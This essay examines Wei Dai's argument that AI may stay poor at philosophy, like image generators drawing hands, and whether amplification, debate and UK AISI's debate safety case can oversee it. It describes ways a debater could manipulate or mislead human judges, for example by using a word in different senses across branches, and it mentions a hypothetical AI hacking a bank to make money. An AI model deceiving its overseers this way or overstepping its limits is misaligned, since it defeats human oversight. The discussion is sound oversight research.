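# Wei Dai's "AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?" and whether human oversight can make AI good at philosophy

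## Dai's question and the background to it

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, including b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that Bitcoin's creator later cited. He has also written for many years about AI safety, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and the nature of philosophy. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him about these subjects in June 2026.

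In January 2024 Dai posted *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. He asks whether future AI will be bad at philosophy while excelling at other things, much as image generators at the time drew convincing landscapes but deformed hands. Stable Diffusion, the generator he was using, often gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs, and the usual fixes did not help much. He later noted in a comment that hands had got a lot better. He answers that philosophy looks like the harder problem, because few people can be sure that an argument is wrong, whereas anyone can see when a hand is.

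Dai's post doesn't mention amplification or debate, two methods of training AI with human judges, although he has criticised such methods for years. A LessWrong commenter brought them up, asking why AI would not pick up philosophy by default from the existing literature and human evaluation. Dai replied that he was uncertain about many of the commenter's questions, that this uncertainty "leaves a lot of room for risk", and that his 2019 post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explained his view better. The connection between amplification and AI's ability to do philosophy also appears in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his November 2025 list of AI risks he has tried to make clear to others. The list includes his objections to amplification, and he ends it by saying that many of the problems are philosophical and so raise the question of whether AI will be any good at philosophy.

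### What metaphilosophy is

Dai uses "philosophy" to mean trying to answer questions that we have no established method for answering. One of his examples is whether our moral circle should include insects. Biologists broadly agree on how to test whether a bee avoids a place where something hurt it, but no experiment can determine how much the bee's interests should weigh against a farmer's. People argue about that question from intuitions about cases and from general theories of ethics, and they disagree about which to revise when the two conflict.

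Metaphilosophy is the study of what people are doing when they reason about such questions, and of what makes that reasoning good. In a comment under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai explained that solving it would mean understanding philosophy at least as well as we now understand what doing mathematics or science consists of. He reached the subject by repeatedly asking where the previous one came from. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recounts going from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, then to decision theory at about 25, and at about 35 to the question of what philosophers are doing when they argue about decision theory.

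The idea of solving metaphilosophy presupposes that there is a right way to do philosophy. A commenter on the 2023 post doubted this, suggesting that people may just reason as their priors and surroundings dispose them to. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

Dai also accepts that a partial solution could be worth having. Replying to a reader of the EA Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he ranked the options by difficulty, with experiments such as fine-tuning a language model to reason better lower down and an explicit understanding of metaphilosophy at the top. He thinks only the hardest option would minimize the risk. He worries that the easier work could produce an AI that only seems to have improved and so gains undeserved trust.

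### Where human judgement enters AI training

Many plans for making AI behave well rely on a human overseer, sometimes helped by AI, whose judgements developers use to train or correct a system.

The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After many comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of three points means about 95 per cent. The developers then adjust the first model over many rounds until its answers score highly. The scores come entirely from the raters' judgements, so if raters prefer bad arguments that read well, the model learns to write them.

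RLHF therefore needs raters who can tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight methods, such as amplification and debate, are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Suppose someone has to decide whether a town should build a flood barrier. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as how often the river will flood and what the barrier would cost, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the replies into an answer. With her assistants she can handle harder questions than she could alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team's answers, and copies of that model become the assistants for the next round. She uses her own judgement to split the question and combine the replies, and each new model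 learns to imitate that judgement. After enough rounds the model may answer questions that no human could, but it will do so using a way of reasoning copied from people.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems, often copies of one model, take opposite sides of a question. They make short statements in turn, each attacking the weak points in the other's case. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which the training then rewards. The judge does not need to be able to check either case in full. If one debater claims that a 200-page safety report supports its side, the other can point to the page that contradicts it, and the judge only needs to read that page. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The verdicts depend on human judgement. Developers can save labour by training a model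 to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates, but that model's standards still come from people.

### Why Dai thinks the matter grave

Dai argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that we find hard. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he adds that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste the future on an astronomical scale if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. A civilisation that spreads across space with a mistaken view of what is valuable repeats the mistake wherever it goes.

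The commenter on the 2024 post asked what, concretely, would go wrong. Dai named more immediate dangers. Technology could outrun the wisdom people need to handle it, and some groups might permanently lock in their present values to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology. AI systems built for persuasion could also manipulate people who have no defence against bad but convincing arguments. The commenter had compared the problem to AI proposing economic policies that look good but are not, and Dai replied that bad economic policies can probably be undone.

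*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways things might still go right. Dai originally saw only the first three. Others came up with the last two, which made him "slightly more optimistic".

1. People settle every philosophical question that matters before they build the AI, and write the answers into it.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. The AI then solves the problems on its own.
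3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to work on the problems.
4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. A "long reflection" follows, in which people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
5. Developers make AI corrigible to its users, meaning that it accepts correction and helps them stay in control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. Enough users must care, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime.

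Dai considers all five together. Given competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination and what he calls human safety problems, he thinks it seems hard to follow any of them without something going wrong. Human safety problems are faults in people that resemble the faults engineers worry about in AI. For example, machine-learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when they face situations unlike those in their training. Human values may fail in the same way when people gain new powers or face choices nobody has faced before.

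In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai points out that training an AI on what philosophers write captures their output but not the hidden state of mind that shapes what they think of next. The long reflection would need an agreement to hold for a very long time, because he thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years.

Dai's five routes may not be the only ones, and the commenter Shmi called the post an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that these were only the routes he and others had found, and that when people look for a long time and every plausible approach seems difficult, this is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi accepted that but offered a counterexample from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has a mathematical inconsistency that led Soviet physicists to reject the approach for years.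 It still has the inconsistency, yet it became the most precise theory in physics. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could likewise make adequate progress on unsettled foundations. The parallel is limited because physicists could check their theory against measurements, and the lack of any such check in philosophy is what worries Dai.

William_S, another commenter, asked how much philosophy a good future needs, and suggested that a pretty good one might need little while only the best possible one needs all of it. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" but did not want to rely on it. William_S accepted that philosophy deserves more effort, because a lot of value may be at stake, but did not think Dai had shown that even a pretty good future is doomed without it. That reading seems right, since the 2019 post assumes that a good future needs a lot of philosophy, and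 Dai argues for this in other essays.

### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the post at the greatest length while preparing a comment on it for his Alignment Newsletter. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought might "just work" if researchers solved alignment and enough overseers cared about the philosophical questions. He was very unsure of this, and he agreed that almost nobody was working on the problem.

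Dai objected that a corrigible AI could still corrupt the values of the people it serves, either by accident or because someone uses it to manipulate them. Shah saw deliberate manipulation as a problem of incentives, better suited to policy work. He argued that overseers who worry about their values drifting by accident can tell the AI so, and a corrigible AI would then take care. Dai doubted that care would be enough. In a fast-moving world, the AI would have to consult its overseer about many things, and some of its questions might corrupt the overseer's values. People who want to be cautious may not know how. Competition between companies would also tend to make AI answer to its users, including careless ones.

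Shah replied that most of these difficulties exist without AI, and that AI could help with them. An overseer and an AI assistant could work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and put off the dangerous questions until they had one. Shah suggested that they could also attempt metaphilosophy together, since any work people can do on it now should only become easier with a corrigible AI.

Dai answered that "solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem". If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI will probably not help much with it either, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology.

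Shah thought this could mean one of two things. Metaphilosophy might be too hard for AI to help with, but that would be true whether or not anyone works on it today, so Dai has given no reason to start. Or AI might be unable to help because humans never tried, but Shah saw no good argument for that. The first objection fails if humans have an ability to make slow progress in philosophy that AI will lack, because an early start would then be worth something. But Dai had not shown that AI will lack this ability, and Shah named this as the crux. He wanted to see arguments that a corrigible AI cannot help with hard philosophical problems.

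Shah also changed the question to whether AI would make the gap between technology and philosophy grow faster than it would have anyway, since technology already advances faster. He guessed that the gap might even shrink, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophical progress, which leaves more room for improvement. But he called his intuitions here extremely fragile and probably wrong.

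Dai expected the gap to widen for two reasons. The most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is to train models on what human philosophers visibly do, but he thought this riskier than leaving the work to humans. Nobody had proposed anything better, so people would have to accept either the risk or the gap. Developers might also invest more in technical ability than in philosophical ability, because the market pays more for it. This second reason holds whatever philosophy turns out to be, but the first depends on whether an overseer can recognise good philosophy when an AI produces it.

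## The argument by analogy: why hands were hard to draw, and how philosophy differs

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai lists five explanations he had seen for why image generators drew hands so badly:

1. A hand can take a great many poses, touch objects in many ways and appear from many angles, and a generator has to learn all of them.
2. Each picture shows only part of a hand, because other objects or the hand itself often hide the rest.
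3. Most hands in the training pictures are tiny and at very low resolution, so a model learns little from them.
4. Hands make up too small a share of the data for the model to devote much capacity to them. Dai thinks the training objective probably makes this worse, because it does not match what people care about.
5. Developers have not yet collected enough good pictures of hands and trained on them.

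Dai also describes two workarounds that did help. Users could run a finished picture through a second program that redrew the hands well but took little or no account of what they were holding. Users could also put "hands" in the negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid. Fewer hands then appeared, and those that did looked better. The theory was that the generator would give hands less weight and default to the ordinary poses most common in its training data.

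*HandRefiner* (2023), a repair tool for Stable Diffusion, takes the redrawing approach. It uses a depth map, a grey-scale image showing how far each part of a correct hand is from the viewer, and repaints the bad hand to match. Weak guidance from the map is enough to correct the shape, while strong guidance removes wrinkles and skin texture.

Dai nevertheless calls hands "ultimately not a very hard problem". People recognise a bad hand at once, so developers quickly learn whether a fix works. Hand anatomy is well understood, and engineers can build that knowledge into their tools. If there are too few good pictures, someone can take more. He argues that philosophy has several of the same difficulties but none of these advantages.

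| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data is scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the available data is unhelpful | Yes: tiny, unclear hands | Yes: much of what carries the label "philosophy" |
| The subject is a small share of the data | Yes | Yes |
| People can easily make more good data | Yes: take more photographs | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes: anatomy | No |
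| People can easily see whether the work is improving | Yes | No |

The last row matters most. If people could reliably recognise good philosophy, they could sort the existing texts and pay for more, so money would mostly solve the shortage of data. But the "no" is too strong for some parts of philosophy. A logician can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. Such checks would remove some bad arguments from the dispute about the bee and the farmer, but they would not determine how much weight the bee deserves.

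Even in pictures, some errors are much easier to see than others. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes an experiment by Groh, Kamali and colleagues in which people tried to tell AI images from real ones. Participants found anatomical errors easiest to spot. They did worst on images where something would not work in practice, such as a woman holding a sandwich sideways. Viewers have to think about how the world works to catch that kind of error, and the flaws in a bad philosophical argument are probably more like that than like anatomical errors.

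### Whether hands were really worse

John Wentworth, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that the generators were any worse at hands than at other things. A girlfriend who practises drawing had often told Wentworth that hands and faces are hard because people readily notice anything odd in them. Wentworth suggested that the landscapes in Dai's post might be just as bad without anyone noticing. Dai answered that a human artist who could produce landscapes that good would certainly not draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that this comparison still judges a picture by how good it looks to people.

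Another commenter pointed out that if Wentworth is right and human sensitivity is the cause, faces should come out badly too. A quick trial with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, seemed to confirm this, since the faces and hands looked about equally off.

Someone who had worked with earlier generators disagreed. Faces were the first big success of neural image generation, because a face usually points the same way and has two eyes, one nose and one mouth. Almost everything about a hand varies more, including which way it points and how many fingers are visible. StyleGAN, an older face generator, made faces that people struggled to tell from photographs, and usually an earring or the background gave the picture away. When Stable Diffusion came out, people loved its faces and complained about its hands. The commenter who had run the trial then conceded that asking for particular emotions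 had probably made the faces harder to generate.

Later evidence also points to a difference between hands and faces. *PoseDreamer* (2026), which describes a system that generates pictures of people, reports an inspection of 100 random samples that had passed the system's filters. Three had faults in the hands and none had faults in the face. This is a small sample from one system, and the defender of faces had said that people forgive a good deal in a face, so Wentworth could still be partly right. But a sixth finger is an error whether or not anyone is sensitive to it, so the weakness in hands seems real.

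If Wentworth were right, image generators would look good wherever viewers don't look closely, and philosophy would correspond to the landscapes rather than the hands. That would be no more comforting, because readers who miss bad arguments would think the AI was good at philosophy, which is the undeserved trust that Dai fears.

### What would count as good data

Another LessWrong commenter thought the post blurred two meanings of "no training data". The first is that good data may exist, and people may be able to recognise it, but collecting and organising it takes work. The commenter put hands in this group, because nearly anyone can sort pictures of them into "OK" and "bad" and others will broadly agree. The second, where the commenter put philosophy, is that people may have no clear definition of good data, so they cannot say whether it exists. Dai replied that he was uncertain, gave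 some credence to each possibility, and may have written the post to cover both without separating them.

If good philosophy is merely scattered, a developer could hire philosophers to find it. But if nobody can say what good philosophy is, the developer would face the same problem in choosing which philosophers to hire.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy showed how serious that choice could be. Academic philosophy is broadly split between analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument and logic, and continental philosophers, who work in schools such as phenomenology, which starts from the structure of lived experience. The commenter imagined a language model, trained to produce exquisite philosophy, that wrote everything in the manner of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Asked how to know whether something is true, it would write about the instability of language. An analytic reader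 would call this bad philosophy, and a committed phenomenologist would say the same of a plain answer about evidence and logical reasoning.

The commenter argued that neither side could persuade the other, because each had already chosen a different standard for successful communication. The commenter added that everyone would want a superhuman AI philosopher to belong to their own tradition. ChatGPT already seemed quite analytic by default, which the commenter's continental friends disliked. The commenter asked Dai how he would settle the disagreement between traditions, and whether it was risky to ignore it when filtering training data.

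Dai agreed that this was a hard part of the problem and offered a partial plan. He would first solve metaphilosophy for both kinds of philosophy, probably using analytic methods, and then use what he learned to decide what to do next. He thinks the debate is hopeless today because nobody understands what people are really doing when they do either kind. But the plan would probably start from the analytic side, and the commenter had already said that a solution that doesn't move non-analytic thinkers at all isn't a solution. Dai did not explain why an analytic account of Derrida would move a Derridean.

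Dai did not know what would happen if metaphilosophy is still unsolved when AI takes off, but he guessed that developers would "use their taste in philosophy" to filter the data and everyone else would hope for the best. This could easily happen. Another reader, for example, wondered about fine-tuning a model on Shelly Kagan's lectures on death, work by Derek Parfit and David Lewis, and perhaps an online encyclopedia of philosophy. All three philosophers are analytic, so a developer who started from that list would have largely settled the choice between the traditions without discussing it.

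### What happened to hands

Image generators were already getting better at hands when Dai wrote. Velie reported in *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands* (2023) that Midjourney, a commercial generator, released a version in March 2023 that could draw hands with five fingers, though not every time. Dai was describing the best open-source models, so part of what he saw may have been a gap between open-source and commercial tools.

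Progress after that was uneven. In 2025, Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* still listed six fingers among the classic mistakes that AI tools often made. *HandEval* (2025) describes a fake photograph of a child that was exposed partly by a six-fingered hand, and says hands lag behind the high overall quality of generated images. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, Furze (2026) dates the noticeable improvement in major models to late 2024, and was willing to bet that by January 2026 the average online viewer could no longer reliably tell real from fake. Hundreds of thousands of people had tried Furze's online game in the previous year, and very few had scored ten out of ten. However, a perfect score is hard to get, and the game covers much more than hands.

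Complicated scenes remained difficult. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts with several people or objects touching and overlapping, gave them to Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX, and asked people to mark the defects in 600 of the pictures. Most judges found no defect in 136 pictures of objects and scenes, but in only 18 pictures of people and hands, although each category made up about half the prompts. These judgements depend on what people notice, so Wentworth could attribute some of the gap to judges being more sensitive to defects in people and hands.

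The published repairs use the advantages Dai listed. *RHanDS* (2024) builds in anatomy by fitting a three-dimensional model of a hand to the malformed one and using the corrected shape to guide the redrawing. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) describes other fixes that fine-tune on selected pictures or feed in three-dimensional hand measurements. It adds that most of them deal with large, clearly visible hands in a realistic style. For video, *InfinityHuman* (2025) introduces 10,000 paired images of hands and trains its generator with a reward for realistic hands, because people see hand errors so clearly.

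In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how precise the feedback has to be. They took generated pictures with sound anatomy and damaged one part of each, so the good and bad versions were almost identical elsewhere. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 such pairs and kept 10,652. Training on these pairs cut the share of pictures with an anatomical error from 41.7 to 28.9 per cent for FLUX.1-dev, and from 87.3 to 76.4 per cent for SDXL, an older model. An AI judge counted the errors, and it agreed with people 82 per cent of the time.

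The same researchers also tried ordinary preference data, which ranks two separately generated pictures. With the same training method, this barely changed FLUX.1-dev's figure, leaving it at 41.5 per cent, while the damaged pairs lowered it to 29.3. The model learned very little about anatomy from general judgements of which picture was better. To make damaged pairs in philosophy, someone would have to take an argument known to be sound and spoil it in a known place. Adding a logical error is feasible, but nobody can deliberately give a bee's interests the wrong weight without first knowing the right one.

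Explicit knowledge also has gaps when developers turn it into an automatic score. A LessWrong commenter had suggested that software could locate the joints in a picture and check whether they fit a real skeleton. *PoseDreamer* rewards its generator in a similar way, by comparing the positions of points on the body. Its developers report that the score doesn't penalize anatomical errors that leave those points in place. They could discover this only because people can spot such errors by looking at the pictures.

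These studies mostly concern open models and do not establish what improved the commercial ones. Larger models and more data may account for much of the improvement, without any special attention to hands. That would count somewhat against Dai, since it would mean a lagging skill can catch up as a by-product of general progress. But extra data helps more with hands than with philosophy, because almost every photograph of a hand shows a correct one, without anyone having to judge it. Philosophers contradict one another, so a larger library of philosophy also contains more mistakes.

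### Drawing hands and counting fingers

In his 2025 comment on the improvement in hands, Dai added that leading models still could not count fingers in an existing picture. He showed four of them an image with eight fingers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve.

The failure was general at the time. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take in images and answer in text. When shown altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, the models counted correctly about 17 per cent of the time on average. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the inner workings of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as it read a six-fingered hand as having five. The study found a path from the visual concept of a hand to the number five and nothing that corresponded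 to six, so the model was recalling how many fingers hands have.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit with 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with a changed number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. The habit was strongest when parts were missing, as in Dai's picture.

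Turning on step-by-step reasoning, which was off in the main tests, added only 3.8 points on average for four models. Warning the models that some pictures were altered added 4.3. Making the open models attend more to the parts in question added 3.3, which suggests that they had some of the evidence but underused it.

Some newer models do better. In August 2026, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* retested models on a picture of a hand that had fooled leading models a year earlier. GPT and Gemini now counted the fingers correctly but Claude Fable 5 did not, although a reader reported that Fable 5 got it right at every setting. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that two Gemini models scored close to the maximum on ordinary photographs with few objects. Marking the objects while counting raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on those photographs from 65.6 to 78.9 per cent but did not reliably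 help the other models. These results are compatible with those from *CounterCount*, because ordinary photographs do not test whether a model will notice an unusual number.

Drawing fingers and counting them therefore improved at different times. This supports part of Dai's argument, that AI abilities can be very uneven and that a skill can lag for years even when the subject is simple. It also means that a model that gets better at writing philosophy may not get better at checking it.

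AI's later success at drawing hands gives little reason to expect the same in philosophy. Dai predicted that success because of advantages that he thinks philosophy lacks. But the analogy cannot establish that philosophy lacks them. It only identifies what someone would have to supply: more good examples, an understanding of the principles, or a dependable way to see errors.

Dai has suggested one experiment that resembles the work with damaged hands. Researchers would fine-tune a language model purely for persuasion, then somehow subtract the resulting changes from a model's internal settings, in the hope of an AI that relies less on tricks that persuade without valid reasoning. The experiment would produce bad examples easily, but someone would still have to judge whether the modified model's arguments were any better.

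## The theoretical argument: why amplification and debate may fail at philosophy

Amplification and debate are meant to give people a reliable way to spot errors, which philosophy seems to lack. Dai doubts that they can, and explains why in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which he says was largely inspired by the 2018 debate proposal. His argument is about the nature of philosophical disputes, so it doesn't depend on how well any particular AI performs.

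### Disputes with no last round

In mathematics, a proof can end a dispute. Finding one may take centuries, but checking it takes far less time, because each step has to follow by a rule everyone accepts. If someone finds a faulty step, the author repairs it or withdraws the proof. Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however hard they are to find.

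Philosophers have no such list of accepted steps. A commenter under the post explained that someone may always think of a new objection to a step, and someone else may then undermine that objection, so each round of debate adds another layer. Another commenter gave the example of knowledge, which philosophers had defined as justified true belief for 2,300 years before Gettier thought of counterexamples. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but few people would say she knows it.

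Dai conjectures that there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical problem. The commenter who described the layers of objections thought philosophy might still rest on axioms that people cannot yet find.

Dai models this with a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer when it halts. A General Turing Machine can revise its output and never has to halt. It solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and the final version is correct.

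For example, suppose the correct answer is 1. The machine writes 1, changes it to 0 at step 10, changes it back to 1 at step 1,000 and never changes it again. An observer who stops at step 100 gets the wrong answer, 0. An observer who stops at step 2,000 gets the right answer but cannot know that it is final, since the 0 also stood unchanged for 990 steps.

The comparison assumes that people would reach the right answers in philosophy if they had enough time. Dai hopes so, but he has said that any such progress happens "in some mysterious way that I wish I understood".

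### What training can copy

Someone who depended on such a machine but could not take it apart might train a model to imitate it. Dai sees two difficulties. The machine may have an internal state that outsiders cannot observe, and without understanding the machine, nobody can tell whether the copy will end up with the same answers. In the illustration, a model trained on the first 500 steps would learn that the machine had settled on 0.

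Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B:** They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
- **C:** What they have considered changes a hidden state of mind, which changes how they do A and B.

A philosopher working on the bee and the farmer might invent a test case (A) and decide that it refutes a theory (B). After ten years of this, she may distrust test cases altogether and look for a different kind of argument (C).

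Dai thinks machine learning might capture B, because people can supply verdicts for a model to learn from. Developers could then search for the arguments that the model scores highest, which he thinks has some chance of working. But he thinks A has too few examples to learn from and C leaves nothing to observe, and he sees no reason to be confident that an AI can do without A and C, especially in the long run. Searching through more arguments also makes it more likely that developers will find one that the model overrates.

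Dai wrote this in 2019, and his doubt about A now looks too strong, because language models readily propose philosophical arguments. His doubt about C has held up better. Developers can retrain a model when standards change, but they would have to get the new standards from people.

A commenter suggested getting around the problem by building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and testing them against one another and against human reasoning held out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of them found acceptable. The commenter was optimistic that this would yield something good fairly early, but called the optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

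Dai replied that all the models might fail on classes of philosophical problems that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody would know to test for them. He thought the plan could work but was much riskier than understanding philosophy properly or letting a group of the best thinkers work in safety without time pressure.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the models have similar origins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI safety research. It imagines ten papers by AI agents, each finding that the next AI is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. AI systems share training data and methods, and human reviewers share biases, so several of them can easily make the same error. The same would apply to ten models trained on the same philosophical literature.

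### Amplification and knowledge that people cannot state

The IDA entry in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* links to a post in which Dai raises a related problem for amplification. Christiano had proposed keeping each piece of a task small, partly because a long or strange input might corrupt the person who reads it.

Dai compares this to translation. A skilled translator knows a lot that she cannot put into words and can use only when she sees a whole sentence in context. If she sees only a word or two at a time, most of that knowledge is useless. Christiano recognised and accepted this loss, and described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

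Dai thinks the loss would go well beyond translation. To help someone while keeping her in control, an assistant has to work out what she means, what she values and how to balance her competing wishes. People do this with knowledge and judgement they cannot fully describe. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally. The AI could try to learn the missing skills from books or other people, but large pieces of this material might corrupt whoever handles them, and small pieces would again leave out too much.

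Christiano answered by separating mistakes from disloyalty. Suppose an AI, told to make money, hacks a bank because it has not realised that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He thought a competent AI would probably avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake would not stop people from correcting the AI. He hoped to find a starting point from which an AI would remain corrigible and become more competent with each round of amplification. Dai admitted he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

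Dai also worried that human metaphilosophy might depend on gradual changes in the brain that people cannot articulate and machine learning cannot capture, which is part C of his later model. Christiano replied that an amplified AI need not solve this, since it could admit ignorance or leave the question to some other process. He accepted that moral progress might then slow relative to other kinds of progress. Dai objected that the AI would need some skill in metaphilosophy to know when to admit ignorance.

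Christiano's defence, if it works, shows that amplification can keep AI under human control, but not that it can produce good philosophy. It therefore leaves open Dai's fear that moral progress will slow relative to technology. In a 2025 comment under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of his objections and attempted solutions, but that Dai was not convinced the solutions work.

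### The debate safety case

In May 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the use is AI research inside a company, and the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements.

The argument starts from an imaginary procedure that lays out every argument and counterargument as a branching tree and has a simulated human judge assess the end of every branch. This would take far too much computation to run, but UK AISI hypothesises that it would give true answers, and that a debate between two skilled opponents can reach nearly the same result by following one branch. In theory, debaters with perfect play and unlimited computing power can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer even when a full proof would be exponentially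 long. But this requires each branch to end in something the judge can assess correctly, and if Dai is right about philosophy, some branches may never reach such a point.

UK AISI's safety case explicitly assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases will not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. UK AISI proposes comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields like mathematics, but notes that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers. It expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

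The sketch also describes how a debater might make an error familiar to philosophers, defining the same word differently in different branches so that an invalid argument looks valid to judges who each see only one branch. In the dispute about the bee, the debater could use "interests" in one branch to mean whatever helps an organism survive and in another to mean what it consciously feels.

Dai commented that debates might raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before. People usually handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow. A judge might give a confused answer, or a debater might find an input that manipulates the judge. Someone pointed out that the sketch deals with unfamiliar questions by continuing to train the system while it is in use. Dai replied that the problem could also arise during the original training.

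Geoffrey Irving, who works on the institute's alignment team, broadly agreed with Dai's concerns. He planned to assume that people are usually right about ordinary questions, and to look for forms of debate that report uncertainty when questions become too different from these. He accepted that this method would not be competitive with less careful ones if people needed AI advice mainly on the unusual questions. He also suggested replacing some human judgements with formal rules, but this requires some formal understanding of the philosophy involved, "which may be rough".

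Dai thought the formal rules would fail because people cannot quickly become confident that a formalisation of a philosophical idea is correct. Several formalisations that looked good turned out to be flawed, and he gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction as examples. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones.

The institute's researcher replied that these theories have stood the test of time the way Newton's physics has, which is wrong but works over a large range. The researcher was more hopeful than Dai about making progress on the hard philosophy, and about solving other useful problems if that fails, but was not at all confident. Dai asked what would happen if an AI trained by debate had to use Newtonian physics for every physics question. He expected disaster, especially if the AI had adversaries,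 because nobody can formally say where the philosophical theories stop working.

The researcher answered that long before people had relativity or quantum theory, they knew roughly where Newton's physics had been tested. Debate might likewise establish that a question falls outside the range where a theory is safe to use, even if it cannot show people the better theory the AI has found. The AI could then refuse to answer, which would limit what people could do with it. The researcher conceded that this is tolerable only if people do not need the better theory to survive competition. Dai thought decision theory was much more confused than this comparison suggests.

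Another commenter argued that Dai had combined two problems. The first is that some questions have answers that are hard to find, which will come up in technical subjects before it does in philosophy. The second is that other questions, including those in ethics, may have no true answer, so people have to deliberate about what they want. The commenter agreed that choosing badly there could waste most of the future's value, but thought this had nothing to do with whether debate works. This argument defends debate as a technical method, but it also implies that debate alone would not settle how much the bee's interests count.

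Benjamin Hilton and Irving developed the idea of reporting uncertainty in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. When both play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives that many errors.

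Suppose that ε is 1 per cent and that hard moral questions make up half a per cent of the questions people ordinarily face. Bob can then replace every human answer to them, so Alice cannot win any argument that depends on such an answer, and the method avoids philosophical mistakes by reaching no philosophical conclusions. Developers could instead calculate the fraction over the questions that debates produce. But if many of those are philosophical, they would have to assume that people are nearly always right about philosophy, which Dai doubts.

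A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers to check against. The reply was that larger teams with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly, though this second option is not "amazing". The first method may not help much with philosophy, because more time has not brought philosophers to agreement. The second measures usefulness rather than human error.

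The institute's researchers have since become more explicit about the limits. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, write that human judgement is systematically flawed on some research tasks that lack clear criteria. They say debate may not work for these tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

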